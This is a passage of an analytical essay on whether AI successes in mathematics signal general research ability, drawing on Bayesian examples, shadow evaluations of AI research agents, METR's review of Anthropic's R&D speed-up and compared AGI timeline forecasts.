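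The survey recorded which models people used and their general opinion of AI in mathematics, so its organisers could check whether the two are related. It would be better to run an experiment in which researchers give some mathematicians and philosophers, chosen at random, a week to work on a problem of their own with the strongest available model, and then ask everyone in the study about the risks.

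### Exempting one's own work

People may also assume that a machine cannot do the part of the work they do themselves. In Tsimerman's account, people first said that AI could speak but would never do mathematics, then that it could win contests but would never do research, and now some say it will never build theories. An applied mathematician in the survey was comfortable betting that AI would not replace people who understand several fields and can apply that understanding in new ways.

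This pattern suggests bias but doesn't prove it. People know their own work best, so they are more likely than outsiders to notice real difficulties in it. And many mathematicians make no exception for their own field. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggested in The Washington Post that mathematicians may be "the canaries in the coal mine" for other fields. The only good argument one survey respondent could think of for taking a mathematics degree was that no other degree seemed safer from AI.

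The most direct test is the question that the surveys left out: when will AI do good research in your field, and when will it do so in the others? Suppose mathematicians and philosophers gave these average dates, which are invented:

| | AI does good research in mathematics | AI does good research in philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians say | 2028 | 2032 |
| Philosophers say | 2028 | 2050 |

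The two groups agree about mathematics but differ by 18 years about philosophy. Philosophers could be making an exception for their own field, or mathematicians could be underestimating how hard philosophy is. To find out which, the survey would need to include questions about events that can be checked within a year or two, such as whether a leading journal will accept an AI-written paper after blind peer review. If philosophers underestimated AI in philosophy but judged it accurately in other fields, that would be good evidence that they were making an exception for their own. If they were right about both, their doubts probably came from knowing the subject.

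## What the record implies for forecasts of AI capability

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. In philosophy, the best-known success is one article whose thesis a philosopher supplied. Someone forecasting when AI will be able to do every kind of research could take the mathematical results as evidence of a general ability to reason that will soon appear in other fields. Alternatively, the results may show only what AI can do when somebody has stated a problem precisely and a computer can check the answer, conditions that much research does not meet.

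### Reasons for the broad and the narrow reading

One reason for the broad reading is that the unit-distance proof came from a general-purpose OpenAI model, not one built for geometry. Another is that a proof as long as the Navier–Stokes paper requires a system to keep many steps consistent and drop approaches that fail, as any long project does.

Experts have also repeatedly doubted that AI would soon do things that it then did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of AI against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower progress. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders. Todd found that someone would have forecast well by expecting what these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

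Forecasting partly tests whether ability carries over, because it seems to depend on judgment about messy events. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a human forecaster recalls doubting that language models were suited to forecasting, because they seemed poor at finding insights near the frontier of knowledge. The forecaster dropped this doubt after models solved open mathematical problems. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its benchmark. The forecaster works with a company that makes such agents, but the benchmark belongs to the institute.

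However, ordinary forecasting questions eventually have answers that anyone can check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test by the institute on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI systems did significantly worse on these, and experts think they still trail the best human forecasters. The narrow reading would predict this gap, because nobody can score a conditional forecast unless the condition comes about, but the gap may be closing.

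Schneier and his co-author support the narrow reading by comparing the mathematical results to earlier successes at Go and protein folding, where AI also found promising directions among a huge number of possibilities. The systems that mastered Go did not go on to do research in other fields, but developers built those systems for one task, and language models already do many. Computing power and selection matter too. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and its October solutions were about 9% of the problems it had tried. *Math after AI* calls solving open problems a straightforward way to dispel scepticism, which gives companies a reason to concentrate on the work that makes AI look most capable. The paper also warns that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories is bound to be disappointed.

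### How much one solved problem should change a forecast

Under Bayes' theorem, the weight of such evidence depends on how much more likely it is if one view is right than if the other is. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the broad view, that AI will be able to do most kinds of research within two years of solving a famous mathematical problem. She gives the other 70% to the narrow view, that it won't. She thinks AI has a 90% chance of solving such a problem this year if the broad view is right and a 60% chance if the narrow view is right.

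Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 worlds. The broad view is right in 30 of them, and AI solves the problem in 27 of those. The narrow view is right in the other 70, and AI solves the problem in 42 of those. If AI does solve the problem, she is in one of 69 worlds, and the broad view is right in 27 of them, or 39%. The probability she gives the broad view has risen by only nine points, because she expected a solution under both views.

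| Chance of a solution if the broad view is right | Chance if the narrow view is right | Probability of the broad view after a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 39% |
| 90% | 10% | 79% |
| 3% | 2% | 39% |

The second row describes someone who thought that only a general reasoner could solve a famous problem. Some mathematicians did think this, and they have good reason to change their minds substantially, unless they now reject that assumption. The third row describes someone who thought a solution was nearly impossible. She will be astonished, but she should also end up at 39%, because the ratio of the two chances is the same as in the first row. Because she was so surprised, she has reason to expect AI to solve other precisely stated problems sooner, which is consistent with both views.

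A system that has solved one famous problem will probably solve others whether or not the broad view is right, so later solutions add little evidence for that view. Counting each of ten solved problems as much as the first would mistakenly raise the probability of the broad view from 30% to 96%. A forecaster learns more from work that AI would probably do well only if the broad view were right.

### Machine-learning research without an answer key

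In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI on work of this kind (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They took a central research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An AI agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors graded the result as conference referees would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

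One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for computing and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

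Both agents gave up good ideas too early. In the study of changing data, the agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent on the other question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

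Feedback did not help the agents much. Each agent could send its draft to a second AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. The reviewer identified many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Developers could train models to do better research if an AI reviewer could recognise good work, because its judgements could supply the reward that open-ended research otherwise lacks. These reviews don't show that an AI reviewer can do this, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

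Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's software to check whether their original setup was at fault. This agent found real data to work with, which was an improvement, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and produced nothing new. They could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred methods and knew that AI had written the work. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers released the reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation. Before the experiments, they asked twelve collaborators for predictions, which proved too pessimistic about the engineering. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30%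 chance of at least a weak acceptance, and nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

In the invented example, suppose the forecaster gives such a failure a 50% chance if the broad view is right, since current models may just need another year, and a 90% chance if the narrow view is right. Her probability for the broad view then falls from 39% to 26%, slightly below where it started. Two rejected papers can lower this probability more than a famous proof raised it, because they test the skills on which the two views disagree.

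### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies describe much faster progress in automating research, though the main figures are their own. Anthropic grades its AI research work from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with AI working fully autonomously. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude reached AL4 for 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic says Claude has not reached full autonomy in any area. These ratings measure how much of the work AI does more than how good the work is. The agents in the shadow evaluations also did most of a task from a general instruction, but experts rejected the results.

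Anthropic also reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. He estimates that a researcher's total output has more than doubled if the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

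Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it revealed little, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions. In its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) also warns that people may use AI to quickly finish extra tasks that were hardly worth doing. People can also misjudge their speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes an experiment from early 2025 in which 16 programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had lengthened it by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust such estimates.

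METR has since made the closest outside check. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published their findings on 5 November. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

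Users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company can both be true if something other than the work AI speeds up limits the company's progress.

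The report is hard for anyone else to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts this criticism in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped others go faster. He also says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which is consistent with what Kirgis and colleagues found.

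Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The doubling is therefore weak evidence for the broad reading, but it could still matter a great deal for forecasts. A company can improve a model partly by trying many changes and keeping those that raise a score. If most AI research is like this, AI that is good only at checkable work could help develop its successors faster, and one of those might be good at other work too. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. A forecaster who accepts the narrow reading of the mathematics could therefore still expect general AI soon.

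### Current forecasts of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but each group of forecasters defines it differently. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several forecasts and finds that one of the boldest doesn't define it. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts only "AGI 2027". Benaich scores his predictions every year, but this one will be hard to score without a definition. Of last year's ten predictions, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

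The other forecasts in the table come from a panel of experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, users of Metaculus, and the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI outdoes a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 (median), if before 2100 |
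| Metaculus users | July 2026 | AI passes a long Turing test and exams, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project (Daniel Kokotajlo) | August 2026 | a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 50% before 2029 |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | same event as in August | likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
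| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

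Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. AI that could automate all white-collar work would probably meet the panel's definition too, unless it cost too much. The timing of the forecasts matters more. The panel answered before 11 May, and OpenAI announced the unit-distance proof on 20 May, so the panel's median does not reflect that proof or any later results in mathematics. The Metaculus figure also predates the results of August to November.

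Only the AI Futures Project clearly revised its forecast after September. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They named METR's report as the largest single cause, rather than the Navier–Stokes proof or OpenAI's October release. The Riemann proof came ten days later. Their choice of evidence was sensible, because a measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research bears on their forecast much more directly than a theorem does.

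Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for about 80% of a 90% speed-up, it adds 72%, which agrees with their figure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

They then extended several trends into the future, and most of these pointed to between the second half of 2027 and the middle of 2028. Several of the trends depend on Anthropic's data or on what people in the industry say about their own productivity, which makes the agreement less reassuring. They also published quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors.

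One of their assumptions conflicts with the shadow evaluations. Their main model predicts the earliest date, February 2027, partly because in a typical run AI has the "research taste" of a median researcher by September 2026. Research taste is roughly skill at choosing which experiments to run, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did worst at it. Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better than Opus 4.8, and a shadow evaluation of one would test the assumption directly.

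The group's forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. In February 2026 its members judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, and put AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By April, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for a lesser milestone, the replacement of software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, but swings this large suggest the next report could move the date by another year or more.

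### What competence in philosophy would add

Good philosophy from an AI system would be better evidence for the broad reading than another theorem, because success in a field without automatic checks would be surprising if the narrow reading were correct. It would also show skills that the agents in Kirgis et al. lacked, such as questioning the terms of a problem and recognising when an argument falls short.

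Suppose the forecaster from the earlier example gives the broad view a probability of 39% before she hears about the rejected papers. She thinks the chance that AI would have produced a clearly important philosophical argument by now is 20% if the broad view is right and 5% if the narrow view is right. Learning of such an argument would raise her probability for the broad view to 72%, while finding none would lower it only to 35%. The thin record in philosophy is weak evidence against general research ability because few people have seriously tried to produce such work with AI.

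However, a philosophical success would be hard to recognise. Suppose that when AI has produced nothing important, there is a 10% chance that specialists wrongly hail one of its arguments as important. An apparent success would then raise her probability to 55%, not 72%. Specialists can correct such mistakes by testing an argument for years, but the forecast may be out of date by then. Success in philosophy would also not establish competence in every other field, since a system could write excellent philosophy and still manage a week of experiments badly.

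A shadow evaluation in philosophy would cost much less than the ones in machine learning because it would need no experiments. A philosopher with an unpublished paper would give an AI system only the question the paper addresses, and the system would write its own paper. Other specialists would read both papers without knowing which was which, and say whether either argument would change their own work. If this were done for 50 questions and every result were published, forecasters would have a success rate, although people would still have chosen all the questions.
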